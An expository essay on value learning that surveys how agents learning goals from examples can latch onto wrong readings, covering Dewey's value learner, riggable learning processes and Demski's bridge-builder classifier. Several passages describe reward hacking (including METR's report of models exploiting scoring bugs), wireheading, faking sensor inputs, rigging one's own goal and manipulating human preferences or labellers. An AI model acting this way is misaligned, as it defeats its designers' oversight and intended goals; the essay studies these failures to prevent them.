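# Learning a designer's intended goal from examples, and the risk of overfitting

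## What it means to learn a goal from examples, and how the examples can mislead

Value learning is the attempt to build an agent that infers what to value from evidence and acts on what it infers. The evidence can be situations that people have labelled good or bad, recordings of people at work, judgements about which of two outputs is better, or a rough reward function that a designer wrote by hand. The agent is supposed to learn the intended goal, which is what the designers want it to bring about in the world, whether or not they can write it down. Any finite set of examples fits several goals, so an agent can match every example and still pursue something its designers never wanted.

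Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, use "agent" for a system that pursues goals through a series of actions. An agent's policy is the rule that picks its next action from what it has observed so far. A reward function scores single steps or states, while a utility function scores whole histories or outcomes. In reinforcement learning, designers train a policy to collect as much reward as it can. In inverse reinforcement learning, the learner watches someone act and works out which reward function that behaviour would serve. A world model is the account an agent builds from its observations of how the world works and its current state.

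### Why let an agent learn its goal

Goals are hard to write down. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) considers the instruction to find a process that eliminates cancerous cells from a human body without harming the human. The instruction doesn't rule out stealing resources, filling the biosphere with robotic laboratories or kidnapping people to experiment on. A longer list of prohibitions would still cover only what its writers had thought of. Soares also describes a small real case in which Bird and Layzell (2002) used a genetic algorithm to develop an oscillating circuit. The algorithm turned the printed tracks on its circuit board, which no human had thought of as part of the problem, into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby machines.

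Nobody can write down a rule for recognising a cat in a video, but programmers can train a recogniser on labelled videos. Soares considers the same approach for values, which nobody can write down either. The system would learn from labelled data to rate outcomes, use its world model to predict the outcome of each available action, and take the action whose predicted outcome it rates highest.

Soares argues that a system could be clever enough to work out what its designers meant and still have no motive to do it. Humans know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, yet they use contraceptives without remorse. Designers therefore have to build the pursuit of the intended goal into the system on purpose. Some evidence from working systems came a decade later. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models from several developers that exploited bugs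 in scoring code to get impossibly high scores on test tasks. When the testers asked, the same models showed that they knew users did not want this and disavowed cheating. A model's later answers are weak evidence of what drove its earlier behavior, but they do count against the idea that these models simply misunderstood the task.

### Three readings of one set of examples

In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Demski imagines designers who want an agent to build bridges. They show it many labeled cases, some in which people successfully build a bridge and some in which they do not. The agent has to find a goal that agrees with the labels.

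On the intended reading, the goal is for a bridge to stand. On a recorded-cases reading, the goal is to be in one of the situations that the designers recorded and labelled as bridge-building. This sounds perverse to a person, but it fits the labels, and Demski argues that no further negative example can rule it out. On a sensor-level reading, the goal is for the camera to show a bridge. Writers also call this kind of goal solipsistic, because it concerns only the agent's own inputs.

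| Situation | Intended: a bridge stands | Recorded cases: one of those labelled as bridge-building | Sensor level: the camera shows a bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded case with a bridge in view | yes | yes | yes |
| Recorded case without a bridge | no | no | no |
| New bridge in front of the camera, never recorded for training | yes | no | yes |
| Video of a bridge playing in front of the camera | no | no | yes |

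The agent has only the first two rows to learn from, and the two readings agree on them. The readings differ on the last two rows, where the agent's behaviour depends on which reading it has learned. If it has learned the sensor-level goal, a television set is a cheaper way to succeed than steel and concrete.

Learning from a human's preferences does not by itself solve the sensor-level problem. Soares imagines an operator whose friend must go into hiding. The system can take the friend to safety, or it can abandon the friend somewhere dangerous and spend the savings on making the operator's life more pleasant. In both cases it reports that the friend is safe. An operator who trusts the report may prefer the second outcome based on what they experience, but hardly anyone would prefer it if they knew what had really happened.

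### Two things called overfitting

A reader of Demski's post asked whether the recorded-cases problem is "like overfitting". The reader gave the example of an agent that learns the piano in a green room and takes "playing the piano" to mean playing it in a green room. The answer depends on which of two faults "overfitting" refers to.

In the textbook sense, a model overfits when it fits the noise in its training examples, meaning accidental patterns that will not recur even in other examples from the same source. The standard check is to set aside a random part of the data before training and test the model on it afterwards. A model that has memorised accidental patterns does badly on this held-out data.

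The other fault is to pick the wrong rule when several fit all the data, including the held-out data. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a toy example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, where they trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules sort such pictures correctly: by shape, by number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or by position. All three also work on held-out pictures from the same source, because those pictures have the same regularities. The network had learned position, and its performance fell to chance when the experimenters moved the shapes around.

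A random split protects against the first fault, because noise differs between the two halves, but not against the second, because whatever misled the learner in one half is also present in the other. Geirhos and colleagues reserve "overfitting" for rules that fail on held-out data from the same source. They call a rule that works on that data but fails elsewhere a shortcut, which is what the piano player in the green room has learned.

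In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different predictors with about the same held-out score. In systems for medical imaging, language and other tasks, they changed only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, the number that fixes a network's starting values. The held-out scores stayed about the same, but behaviour on specially designed stress tests varied.

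Goals that a network learns from human judgements have the same weakness. People train a reward model, which is a network, on human judgements to predict how good an output is, then use it to train or select behaviour. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, using the same data but different random seeds. The 25 largest had similar accuracy on held-out comparisons of summaries, averaging 71.4 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 candidate outputs, they picked different ones more than half the time. Some of those differences may be harmless, since several of the 16 could be about equally good. A stronger sign of the weakness is that the outputs a model chose scored significantly lower with models from other pretraining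 runs than with the model that chose them.

### The tank story

A classifier can learn the wrong rule and still pass its test. The usual illustration is a story about tanks. In Soares's version, someone photographed empty woods one day and woods with concealed tanks the next, then trained a classifier to separate the two sets. It did extremely well on photographs held back from training but poorly on new ones. The first day had been sunny and the second cloudy, and the classifier had learned to detect brightness.

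The tank incident probably never happened. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* traces the story through decades of retellings and finds no primary source, only writers who cite one another or call it apocryphal. Almost every detail varies. The tanks are American, Soviet or plywood, and the giveaway is cloud, shadow or how the film was developed. Soares refers to a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, as do Taylor and colleagues, but neither version matches it. The Dreyfuses, who called the story a legend, put the tanks in sunshine and the empty woods under cloud. Soares reverses the weather, and Taylor and colleagues have the network distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones. The retellings also differ on the fault they are meant to illustrate. In some, the network fails on held-out photographs, which would be ordinary overfitting, while in others it fails only on photographs from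 a new source.

The tank story most likely began with a question from the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. In 2013 he recalled hearing a talk, about half a century earlier, on a network that detected tanks, and suggesting from the audience that it had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. He did not claim that anyone had confirmed this. The essay conjectures that the talk was connected with a project on aerial photographs that Laveen Kanal and a colleague described in 1964. Their method worked well enough for the US Army to make the final reports secret, and they seem to have removed overall brightness from the images before classifying them.

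In a documented case from medicine, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health and Mount Sinai Hospital. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2 per cent of the Institutes' images. The researchers measured success by the chance that a network scores a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without, so guessing gives 0.5. A network trained on both sources reached 0.931 on held-out images from those sources, but 0.815 on images from a third hospital system, in Indiana. A rule that ignored the lungs and ranked patients only by hospital would have reached 0.861 on the first test. Networks could also identify where an image came from in over 99.9 per cent of cases for both sources.

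That alone does not prove that the pneumonia network used the hospital as a clue, so the researchers varied how strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia. They drew training sets in which the two sources had equal rates of pneumonia, and others in which the rates differed tenfold. The tenfold difference raised scores on held-out images from the same sources, but not on images from Indiana. The network still scored 0.815 in an unfamiliar hospital system, which is well above guessing, so Geirhos and colleagues go too far when they cite it as a network that predicted reasonably well without learning much about pneumonia. It had apparently learned something about both pneumonia and hospitals, and no one could tell from the held-out score how much each contributed.

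### What more labels can do

Bayes's rule shows when a larger set of examples would solve this problem. A learner comparing two hypotheses starts with prior odds, its relative confidence in them before it sees any evidence. For each label, it multiplies the odds by the label's probability under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. After all the labels, the result is the posterior odds.

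In the tank story, the label on a photograph could mean that the picture is dark or that it contains a tank. Suppose the learner initially favours the darkness hypothesis by 4 to 1, or 80 per cent to 20, because it is simpler. Every picture with a tank is dark and every picture without one is bright, so both hypotheses give each label the same probability, and seeing the label doesn't change the odds. After 10,000 labels, the learner has become very good at predicting labels, but the odds are still 4 to 1.

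Suppose we now add one photograph of a tank in bright sunshine, labelled "tank", and that this label has a probability of 0.99 under the tank hypothesis and 0.01 under the darkness hypothesis. The odds for darkness become 4 × 0.01/0.99, or about 1 to 25, and the probability of the tank hypothesis rises from 20 per cent to 96. Because the hypotheses differ on this photograph, it changes the odds, which 10,000 photographs on which they agree could not do. This is why Taylor and colleagues want learners that look for such cases and ask about them.

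The calculation assumes that both hypotheses fit the data equally well. If the wrong one fits even slightly better, more data from the same source makes the problem worse. For example, if the wrong hypothesis makes each label 1.001 times as probable as the right one does, 10,000 labels will favor it by a factor of roughly 22,000. The pneumonia study is closer to this situation than to a tie, because the hospital does help to predict the diagnosis within the pooled data. More X-rays from the same two hospitals would have strengthened the model's reliance on the hospital.

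In the bridge-builder example, the number of recorded bridges therefore matters less than which interpretation of the goal is simplest for the learner to begin with and whether the examples include a case where the interpretations differ.

### Unforeseen inductions

Soares calls the corresponding mistake in value learning an unforeseen induction. For example, designers might train a system on real cases of happy people, which they rate highly, and real cases of pointless suffering, which they rate low. The labels are correct, but the simplest generalisation may be that human-shaped things that proclaim happiness are valuable. A system that acts on this could build animatronic figures that imitate happy people. One low-rated example of such a figure would count against this generalisation, but a designer could easily leave it out because to a human it is too obvious to mention.

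A classifier with this flaw would do little harm until somebody showed it an animatronic. An agent, however, searches for the outcomes its goal rates highest. To explain why this search leads to cases where the flaw matters, Soares uses a simplified picture that describes outcomes by the number of human-shaped objects that seem happy, their average size and their average moral worth. Nearly all human experience lies in one small region of that space, where the objects are people, about two metres tall. An agent that has learned to value only the number will trade away size and moral worth to increase it. The highest numbers come with very small objects, and the smallest devices that can mimic a smile have little moral worth. The three quantities always went together in the training data, so no example showed that this trade was wrong.

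Soares offers the example as a plausible danger and reports no experiment. The example's weak point is the word "simplest", because what counts as simple depends on the learner. A system with a detailed model of people might find "happy person" as easy a concept as "smiling shape". Soares partly concedes this when he says that such a system may already have the information it needs to work out that humans care more about whether happy-looking things have brains than about nearby breezes. He thinks the unsolved problem is how to make the system use that information when it rates outcomes.

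He also doesn't expect testing to reveal this gap, because designers who forget a dimension of value when assembling the training set will probably forget it again when designing the tests.

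## Dewey's value learner: an agent with a set of possible utility functions

An agent that is unsure what its designers want could keep several candidate goals and weigh each by how likely it is to be right. *Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) turned this idea into a formula by comparing three agent designs. In each design, the agent considers the histories that might follow from an action, where a history is the full record of what it does and observes up to some final step. It estimates how probable each history is, scores each one, and takes the action with the highest average score. The designs differ only in how they score a history.

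### Three ways to score a future

In simplified notation, P(h | a) is the probability of the complete history h if the agent now takes action a, and Σₕ means a sum over all such histories. The reward maximiser picks the action with the highest value of

Σₕ P(h | a) × (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ)

where the r's are the rewards that the agent receives in the course of h. The observation-utility maximiser replaces the rewards with a utility function U that its designers have written:

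Σₕ P(h | a) × U(h)

The value learner has a set of utility functions and a rule, P(U | h), for how probable each one is in the light of a history:

Σₕ P(h | a) × [ Σᵤ P(U | h) × U(h) ]

Suppose a device inside the agent gives a reward of 1 for a finished bridge, and the agent could rewire it to give 100 without a bridge. The reward maximiser compares 1 with 100 and rewires the device. Interfering with a reward signal instead of doing the task is called wireheading. The observation-utility maximiser scores both futures with its current utility function, U, so the bridge scores 1 and the rewired device with no bridge scores 0. The agent can foresee that its later self would rate the rewired device highly, but it doesn't use that later rating to choose. It also has a reason to protect U, because a later self with a different function would stop building bridges. An agent with a sensor-level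 goal could still fake the camera image, because protecting U doesn't protect its inputs.

Dewey defines a reinforcement learner as a planner that maximises expected reward, but trained networks need not fit that definition. Reward in training strengthens whatever behaviour came before it, and the resulting network may or may not plan to get more reward. Demski accepts this objection but still worries about agents that aim at the reward signal. Such an agent does at least as well in training as one that aims at the intended goal, so the rewards cannot favour the intended goal.

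The protection also depends on scoring whole histories, which no real agent could do. *Value learners & wireheading*, a forum post on Dewey's design, considers an agent that looks only N steps ahead. One step later, its successor will plan for a step beyond the present agent's horizon. The present agent gains nothing from that extra step, so it has a reason to modify itself to make its successor look only N − 1 steps ahead.

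### When asking is worth the cost

The same post describes a drone that has to deliver a sandwich to a customer who is at home or at work. The drone gives each possibility a probability of one half. Suppose a delivery is worth 1 if it goes to the right place and 0 if it goes to the wrong one. The drone can find out where the customer is, but doing so subtracts c from this value.

If the drone doesn't ask, it picks a place and its expected utility is 0.5. If it asks, it will deliver to the right place whatever the answer, so its expected utility is 1 − c. Asking is therefore better when c is below 0.5, and guessing is better when c is above 0.5. If the likelier place has probability p, the threshold is 1 − p, so a drone that is 90 per cent sure should not ask if c is above 0.1.

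This result depends on scoring each future with the utility function the drone will have in that future. If the drone instead scored the plan with today's even mixture of utility functions, it would assign 0.5 to a delivery to either place. Asking would then be worth 0.5 − c, so the drone would never ask, however small c is.

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, shows how easily a designer can make this mistake. His agent assigns probability 0.5 to valuing cake and 0.5 to valuing death. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask which value is correct. Scored correctly, asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, while not asking is worth 1.5, because the unsure agent would cause the three deaths. But if the formula uses the probability of each value before the answer instead of after it, asking is worth only 1 and the agent doesn't ask.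 Armstrong calls this the naive version of the problem. Dewey's formula avoids it because P(U | h) depends on the whole history, including the answer.

The example also shows that the scales of the utility functions matter. Three deaths count for more than one cake only because someone chose to value a death under one function as much as a cake under the other. Probabilities can't determine that exchange rate, which determines which goal is easier to satisfy.

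### Whether the agent can steer its own learning

An agent that can gain from having an easier goal might try to acquire one. Dewey holds that a value learner cannot do this on purpose. If its probabilities obey the axioms of probability, it cannot expect any action to raise or lower the probability of any utility function.

The argument is short. Before it acts, the agent can average the probability it will later give to U over all the histories it might see:

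Σₕ P(h | a) × P(U | h) = P(U | a)

If the action doesn't affect which utility function is correct, then P(U | a) equals P(U), and the average is the same for every action. The drone can expect to become certain by asking, but it can't expect to become certain of "home" in particular. Its probability for "home" will rise to 1 half the time and fall to 0 the other half, which averages to the one half it started with.

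The argument also depends on two assumptions beyond the axioms. The first is that P(U | h) is the agent's posterior, derived from the same beliefs it uses to predict histories. The second is that the agent's actions don't change which utility function is correct. The axioms only require that the weights for any one history are not negative and add up to 1, so they don't restrict how the weights may differ between histories.

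Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, drop both extra assumptions. They define a learning process as any rule that assigns probabilities to reward functions for each complete history. (Their reward functions score whole histories, so Dewey would call them utility functions.) A process is *unriggable* if the agent's choice of policy doesn't change the average reward function it expects to end up with. It is *uninfluenceable* if the environment alone fixes the probabilities of the reward functions, so that the agent's history is only evidence about which environment it is in. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but not every unriggable process is uninfluenceable.

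The main example is a child who will become a banker or a doctor and asks one parent which to be. The parent's answer becomes the child's goal. The banker function is easier to satisfy and yields 10, while the doctor function yields 1. Whether the child can rig the process depends on what the child believes about the parents.

| What the child believes | Probability of "banker" if the child asks the mother | Probability of "banker" if the child asks the father | Kind of process |
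|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

In the last row, the child chooses a goal by choosing which parent to ask. Armstrong and colleagues then add a penalty of 1 for asking the mother, under either function. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 from asking the father. Yet asking her is worse than asking the father by both functions, since it gives 9 instead of 10 by the banker function and 0 instead of 1 by the doctor function. Armstrong and colleagues prove that any riggable process can be made to produce a sacrifice of this kind by relabelling its reward functions.

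The child's weights obey the axioms for every history, so the axioms alone don't imply Dewey's claim. The two results differ because only one depends on the assumption that there is a fixed fact about which utility function is correct, and that the agent's weights are its posterior for that fact. In the last row there is no such fact, since "banker" is correct if the child asks one parent and "doctor" is correct if the child asks the other.

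Armstrong had described the same failure in 2015, in what he calls the sophisticated version of cake or death. The agent knows that people will tell it cake is moral if it asks, but its rule treats cake and death as equally likely to be moral until it does. It then values asking at 1 and not asking at 1.5, so it doesn't ask and causes three deaths. Armstrong proposes that an agent that can predict how its values will change should already have those values, a rule he calls conservation of expected ethics. Under this rule, the agent would value only cake even before asking.

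Keeping the expected probabilities fixed is not enough. In another example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent gets a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two reward functions without swapping the sides, so that it is rewarded for losing. Each function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. The agent makes the swap anyway, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Armstrong had also anticipated this gap. His full rule requires the expected probabilities to stay fixed given any particular fact, such as the coin landing heads.

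### The easy and the hard problem of wireheading

Observation-utility agents solve what Demski calls the easy problem of wireheading. If designers have a box that computes the right utility, they should build an agent that uses the box to evaluate its plans, rather than one that predicts the box's output and tries to maximize it. Any plan to tamper with the box then gets a low score, because the box itself is used to evaluate that plan.

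The hard problem arises when no such box exists and the agent must learn the utility from a human. If a drug made people want nothing but the drug, an agent that aims to satisfy whatever the human wants could hand it out, since the human's wants would then be easy to satisfy. *Value learners & wireheading* proposes testing such designs by asking whether pressing a magic button that rewrote human brains would have positive expected utility for the agent.

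Whether Dewey's agent has a motive to manipulate its evidence depends on the rule P(U | h). For any given rule, the expression in square brackets in Dewey's formula is one fixed function of the history. A value learner is therefore an observation-utility maximiser with a composite utility function, as the post points out, and it has no motive to tamper with its own rule for weighing evidence. But if the rule takes people's statements at face value, the agent has a motive to change what they say. A rule that discounts statements the agent itself produced would remove this motive, but someone would have to write it.

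Demski adds that a box inside the agent may not be safe either if its output is hard to compute. He imagines an AI meant to do what an idealised human society would decide after long deliberation. The AI cannot simulate that society, so it has to reason about what the society would decide. If the imagined society built a copy of the AI, and the copy could take over the deliberation, the output of the AI's utility function would depend partly on the AI's own choices, and the easy problem would become the hard one.

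### Ways to remove the incentive

Armstrong and colleagues make a learning process uninfluenceable by tying it to something the agent can't affect. For example, an agent told to maximise the reward function that somebody put in an envelope an hour ago can't change what that function is. If the envelope will be filled an hour from now, the agent can write the message itself. The instruction can instead refer to what people would have written if they had never switched the agent on. The agent can then still write whatever it likes, but it learns nothing about its goal from doing so.

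The idea was tested in a small grid with money on one side of the agent and a stethoscope on the other. The father stands nearby and the mother is further away. Each step reduces the agent's reward by 0.1. The counterfactual agent adopts whatever goal the mother would give it if it went to her.

| What the agent believes | What the ordinary learner does | Its true reward | Reward of the counterfactual agent |
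|---|---|---|---|
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Walks to the mother for an answer it can already predict, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations are equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

The experimenters stipulated that the mother's answer was correct, which favours the agent they built around it. The bottom row mostly reflects that choice. The first two rows are more informative because the ordinary learner goes wrong there even though it can predict what the mother would say.

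Armstrong had earlier tried to make the agent indifferent to changes in its values. Suppose it expects 10 from its present utility function u if it keeps u, and 4 from a new function v if it switches. At the switch, its utility becomes v − 4 + 10. It expects 10 either way, so it gains nothing by causing or preventing the switch, and the constants don't affect its choices afterwards. But an indifferent agent has no reason to keep the updating mechanism working, and it will sacrifice anything it is going to value later for a tiny gain by its present values.

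Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, restrict the agent's actions instead. Their agent has a prior over possible utility functions and treats reward as evidence about which one is correct. When it receives reward r in state s, it keeps only the functions that give s a utility of exactly r. Without a restriction on its actions, the agent would value each future at the reward it expects to see, just as a reward maximiser does, because every remaining function gives the state a utility equal to the reward.

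The chess example has two candidate utility functions, both of which assign 0 to a neutral position. The correct one, which has a probability of 2/3, assigns −1 to a loss, and the other assigns +1. The unrestricted agent loses on purpose and sets its sensor to report a reward of 1. Only the wrong function is consistent with a reward of 1 for a loss, so the agent becomes certain that this function is correct and assigns the result a utility of 1.

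The restriction allows an action only if, for every state the action might lead to, the agent's predicted probabilities of observing each reward match the probabilities it would expect from its prior over utility functions. After the rigged loss, the agent is certain to observe a reward of 1, but its prior gives that reward a probability of only 1/3, so the restriction rules the action out. An honest loss is allowed, and the agent values it at 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, which is worse than the neutral position.

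Everitt and Hutter prove that for any action that passes, the expected posterior for each utility function equals its prior. Dewey claimed this property too, but here the designers enforce it by restricting the agent's actions. The agent still learns from the rewards it receives. In a toy model with 20 states and 10 utility functions, a reward maximiser always chose a state with a corrupted sensor. Under most settings, the restricted agent could choose only states with an uncorrupted sensor.

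The proof covers one action and one reward, and it assumes that the two sets of predictions match whenever the sensor is working properly. To ensure this match, the designers need some states in which they know the sensor is working properly. Two well-chosen states were enough in the toy model. Some interference can still pass the test. In the neutral position, both functions predict 0, so a sensor stuck at 0 looks normal. The human in the model also has a single, fixed utility function, so the proof doesn't address actions that change what a person wants.

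### Where the set and the evidence rule come from

Dewey says that a value learner can learn any unknown utility function, provided that its designers tell it what counts as evidence. They must also supply the set of candidate functions. If the intended function is missing from the set, its prior probability is zero, and Bayes's rule can never raise it. Everitt and Hutter list how to choose a suitable set as an open question.

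*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that simple utility functions represent people's values poorly. On this view, people's values have a rational structure in which some values give rise to others, so a learner should infer values from other values as well as from behaviour. A list of separate utility functions would leave out that structure.

The agent's rule for weighing evidence about utility functions also needs a model of how the human acts. Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that people act nearly optimally for their goals. An agent that assumes this would take a chess beginner's blunder that loses a queen as evidence that the player wanted to lose it. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study people who are still learning to act well. They prove guarantees for some methods of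 inferring such a person's goal and show that in other cases no guarantee is possible. These guarantees rely on assumptions about how the person improves, for example that their choices settle over time into a known pattern of mostly good decisions.

A system that is learning people's preferences may also change them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) starts from this possibility and proposes limits on how far a system may shift someone's preferences or beliefs while it tries to improve their well-being. If preferences can shift this way, the fixed fact that Dewey's argument needs may not exist unless the designers say whose preferences count and at what time. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that even the rule "ask a parent" requires definitions of "asking" and "parent". They also expect that any process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers would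 have to settle most of these questions in advance.

Designers who cannot write down the candidate utility functions could have the agent learn them from labelled situations. The set would then also include the recorded-cases and sensor-level goals, and the designers would still need a rule P(U | h) that favours the intended goal.

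## Demski's bridge builder: a goal classifier trained on labelled situations

In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, a February 2018 post, Demski considers designers who use a trained classifier to supply an agent's goal. They train a network to reproduce the labels on the bridge cases, and the agent then looks for plans whose outcome the network would label positive. Demski compares a network that receives the agent's raw observations with one that receives the state of the agent's world model.

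### Training on observations

If the network's input is the camera image, the agent can get a high score by playing a video of bridge-building in front of the camera. An observation-utility agent is no safer here than a reward maximiser, because even an unaltered network gives the faked image a high score.

The designers can add negative examples, such as a recording in which someone sets up a television that then shows images resembling a positive case. The network can then learn to give a low score to any sequence that begins with a television, but not to the fake image itself, because a perfect fake gives it the same input as a real view. Demski thinks designers could never list every trick in advance, especially if the rest of the system keeps learning while the network stays fixed. He compares adding these examples to punishing a reinforcement learner for tampering with its reward circuits,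 where designers also have to foresee each kind of tampering.

Yudkowsky (2016) had described the same gap in *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data*, using strawberries as the example. When a teacher shows a system an image of a strawberry, the teacher means that something that caused the image is a strawberry, but the system receives only the pixels.

### Training on the world model

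In model-utility learning, the system has two separate learners. The first builds a world model from observations, without labels, and is trained only to predict well. The second, the goal classifier, learns the goal from the labels, but its input is the state of the world model. For each recording, the system first infers what was physically happening, and the classifier then learns which of these physical situations count as bridge-building.

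A bridge and a perfect video of a bridge produce the same image, but the world model represents one as steel over a river and the other as a screen. The classifier can therefore classify them differently, so the intended goal is now among the rules it could learn, which it wasn't when the input was the image. Demski says we might reasonably expect such a system to reject even a trick that no training example covered, and to reject it for the right reason, which is that the plan doesn't involve building a bridge.

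However, the classifier could still learn the sensor-level reading instead. A camera is a physical object, so a good world model includes it, and "the camera's chip is registering a bridge" describes a state of the world just as "a bridge stands" does. A reader of the post raised this point and asked what anyone had hoped to gain from the design.

The labels can now distinguish the two goals. A recording of the television, labelled negative, fits the intended goal and contradicts the sensor-level one. The learner can still make the sensor-level goal fit by adding an exception for televisions, but each new kind of fake in the training set requires another exception, while the intended goal needs no change. Experiments are needed to show how far this works with fakes that nobody thought to label, and researchers have since built test cases for it.

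### The recorded-cases objection

People made the labels, and a good enough world model includes that fact, so the classifier can learn the recorded-cases reading. Demski objects that this reading will always fit the labels at least as well as the intended goal does.

Designers normally remove a wrong hypothesis by finding a case it gets wrong and adding that case to the training set with the correct label. This doesn't remove the recorded-cases reading, because that reading matches the label of any case they add. If they film a television showing a bridge and label the film negative, the reading then counts it as negative too. If they film a new bridge and label it positive, the reading then includes that bridge, although it excluded it before. Only a case labelled both positive and negative would contradict the reading, and the designers can't sensibly give a case both labels.

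*Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, a page on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, discusses a closely related worry. A programmer holds a glove up to a webcam and presses a button to mark it as a positive instance. The programmer is pointing at the glove, and the image and the button press are the finger.

Demski doesn't describe how an agent with the recorded-cases goal would behave, and several answers are possible. If only the original events count, the agent can't bring them about, because they are in the past. Every plan then gets the same score, and the agent's behaviour depends on any other hypotheses it still gives some weight. If a close copy counts, the agent would restage its training sessions, with the same bridges, cameras and labellers. If designers are still adding cases, the simplest plan may be to take over the recording equipment and label something easy as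 a bridge.

Demski separates this reading from "whatever humans would label" as bridge-building. An agent with that goal would accept a new bridge that nobody had recorded, but also a fake good enough to deceive the labellers. One reader of the post imagined such an agent creating "stimuli that would hack your brain if you were alive to see them". The recorded-cases reading also differs from an ordinary narrow reading, such as that of the piano player in the green room. A single recording from a blue room would correct the piano player's reading.

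| Reading | Does a new, unrecorded bridge over a road count? | Does an unrecorded fake that deceives labellers count? | Training example that would count against the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: a bridge over a river | no | no | A bridge over a road, labelled positive |
| Whatever people would label as a bridge | yes | yes | The fake, labelled negative by the person who made it |
| Recorded cases | no | no | None |

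The example in the middle row is less decisive than it looks, because the learner could switch to "whatever people would label a bridge if they knew what the maker of the fake knows". Under that rule, a fake that deceived its own maker would still count as a bridge.

### What wrong labels do

If every label is correct, the intended reading and the recorded-cases reading fit equally well. Mistakes break the tie in favour of the recorded cases. Suppose people label 1,000 situations and get 10 wrong, and suppose the learner, when it tests the intended reading, assumes that each label has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong. Under that reading, the probability of the labels is

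0.99⁹⁹⁰ × 0.01¹⁰ ≈ 4.8 × 10⁻²⁵

The recorded-cases reading is about how people labelled the situations, rightly or wrongly, so it gives the same labels a probability of 1. The evidence favours this reading by a factor of about 2 × 10²⁴, or about 81 bits, since each bit is a factor of 2.

To overcome this, the learner's prior would have to favour the intended reading by more than 2⁸¹ to 1. This requirement is less demanding than it looks, because many formal priors halve a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit needed to write it down. On such a prior, the intended reading has to be more than 81 bits shorter, or about ten characters of ordinary text. However, the required difference in length grows with the number of labels.

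| Labels | Wrong labels | Assumed error rate | Evidence for recorded cases over the intended goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | none |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% | 11 bits |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 81 bits |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 808 bits |

The calculation assumes that the learner follows Bayes's rule, that the mistakes are independent of one another, and that the world-model states show which label each recording received. The last assumption matters most, because without it the learner would need its own list of mistakes. Picking out 10 mistakes among 1,000 labels takes about 78 bits, which would cancel nearly all the gain. The recorded-cases reading needs no list, because the world model already contains the labelling and the prior over goals doesn't penalize a goal for using information in the world model.

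Designers could therefore try to keep all traces of the labelling out of the states they give the classifier. The system then couldn't predict random mistakes in the labels, but it might still predict systematic ones, for example if labellers often take scaffolding for a finished bridge. In that case, "whatever people would label" would fit the labels better than the intended goal.

### Whether the intended goal is simpler

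An obvious reply to Demski is that "a bridge stands" is simpler than a goal that mentions recordings, labellers and one particular system. With perfect labels, any such advantage would be enough to favour the intended goal. With an error rate of 1 per cent, each label would reduce that advantage by about 0.08 bits on average. An advantage of 100 bits would last for about 1,240 labels, and one of 1,000 bits for about 12,400. More careful labelling would therefore protect the intended goal better than adding labels with the same error rate.

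Bridges may be an easy case, but *Alignment By Default* (Wentworth, 2020) argues that even human values might be simple for a trained network to represent. Networks trained only to predict often represent a concept such as "tree" in a simple way, sometimes by the activity of a single artificial neuron. Wentworth calls such concepts natural abstractions. They keep the information about a thing that is relevant far away from it and drop the rest, such as the exact pattern of a tree's bark. Wentworth thinks there is about a 70 per cent chance that a broad class of predictive systems will represent human values in a similarly simple way. A goal learner with access to such a system could score well by using that system's concept of human values, without modelling how people collected the data.

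Noisy labels help in this scenario, unlike in the calculation above, because the learner can't predict the mistakes. Wentworth imagines data so poor that the learner never discovers the details of the collection process. Mistakes that no hypothesis can predict count equally against every hypothesis, so the ready-made concept stays ahead. In the calculation, the learner can predict the mistakes from its world model.

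The data would have to be good enough to single out human values but too poor to reveal how people collected the data, and Wentworth concedes that this window "may not even exist". He judges, without experimental evidence, that the approach has only a 10 to 20 per cent chance of working even if the network represents human values simply. A system that predicts people well would also have concepts for what various groups say about their values, and labels supplied by people might match one of those concepts better than they match human values themselves.

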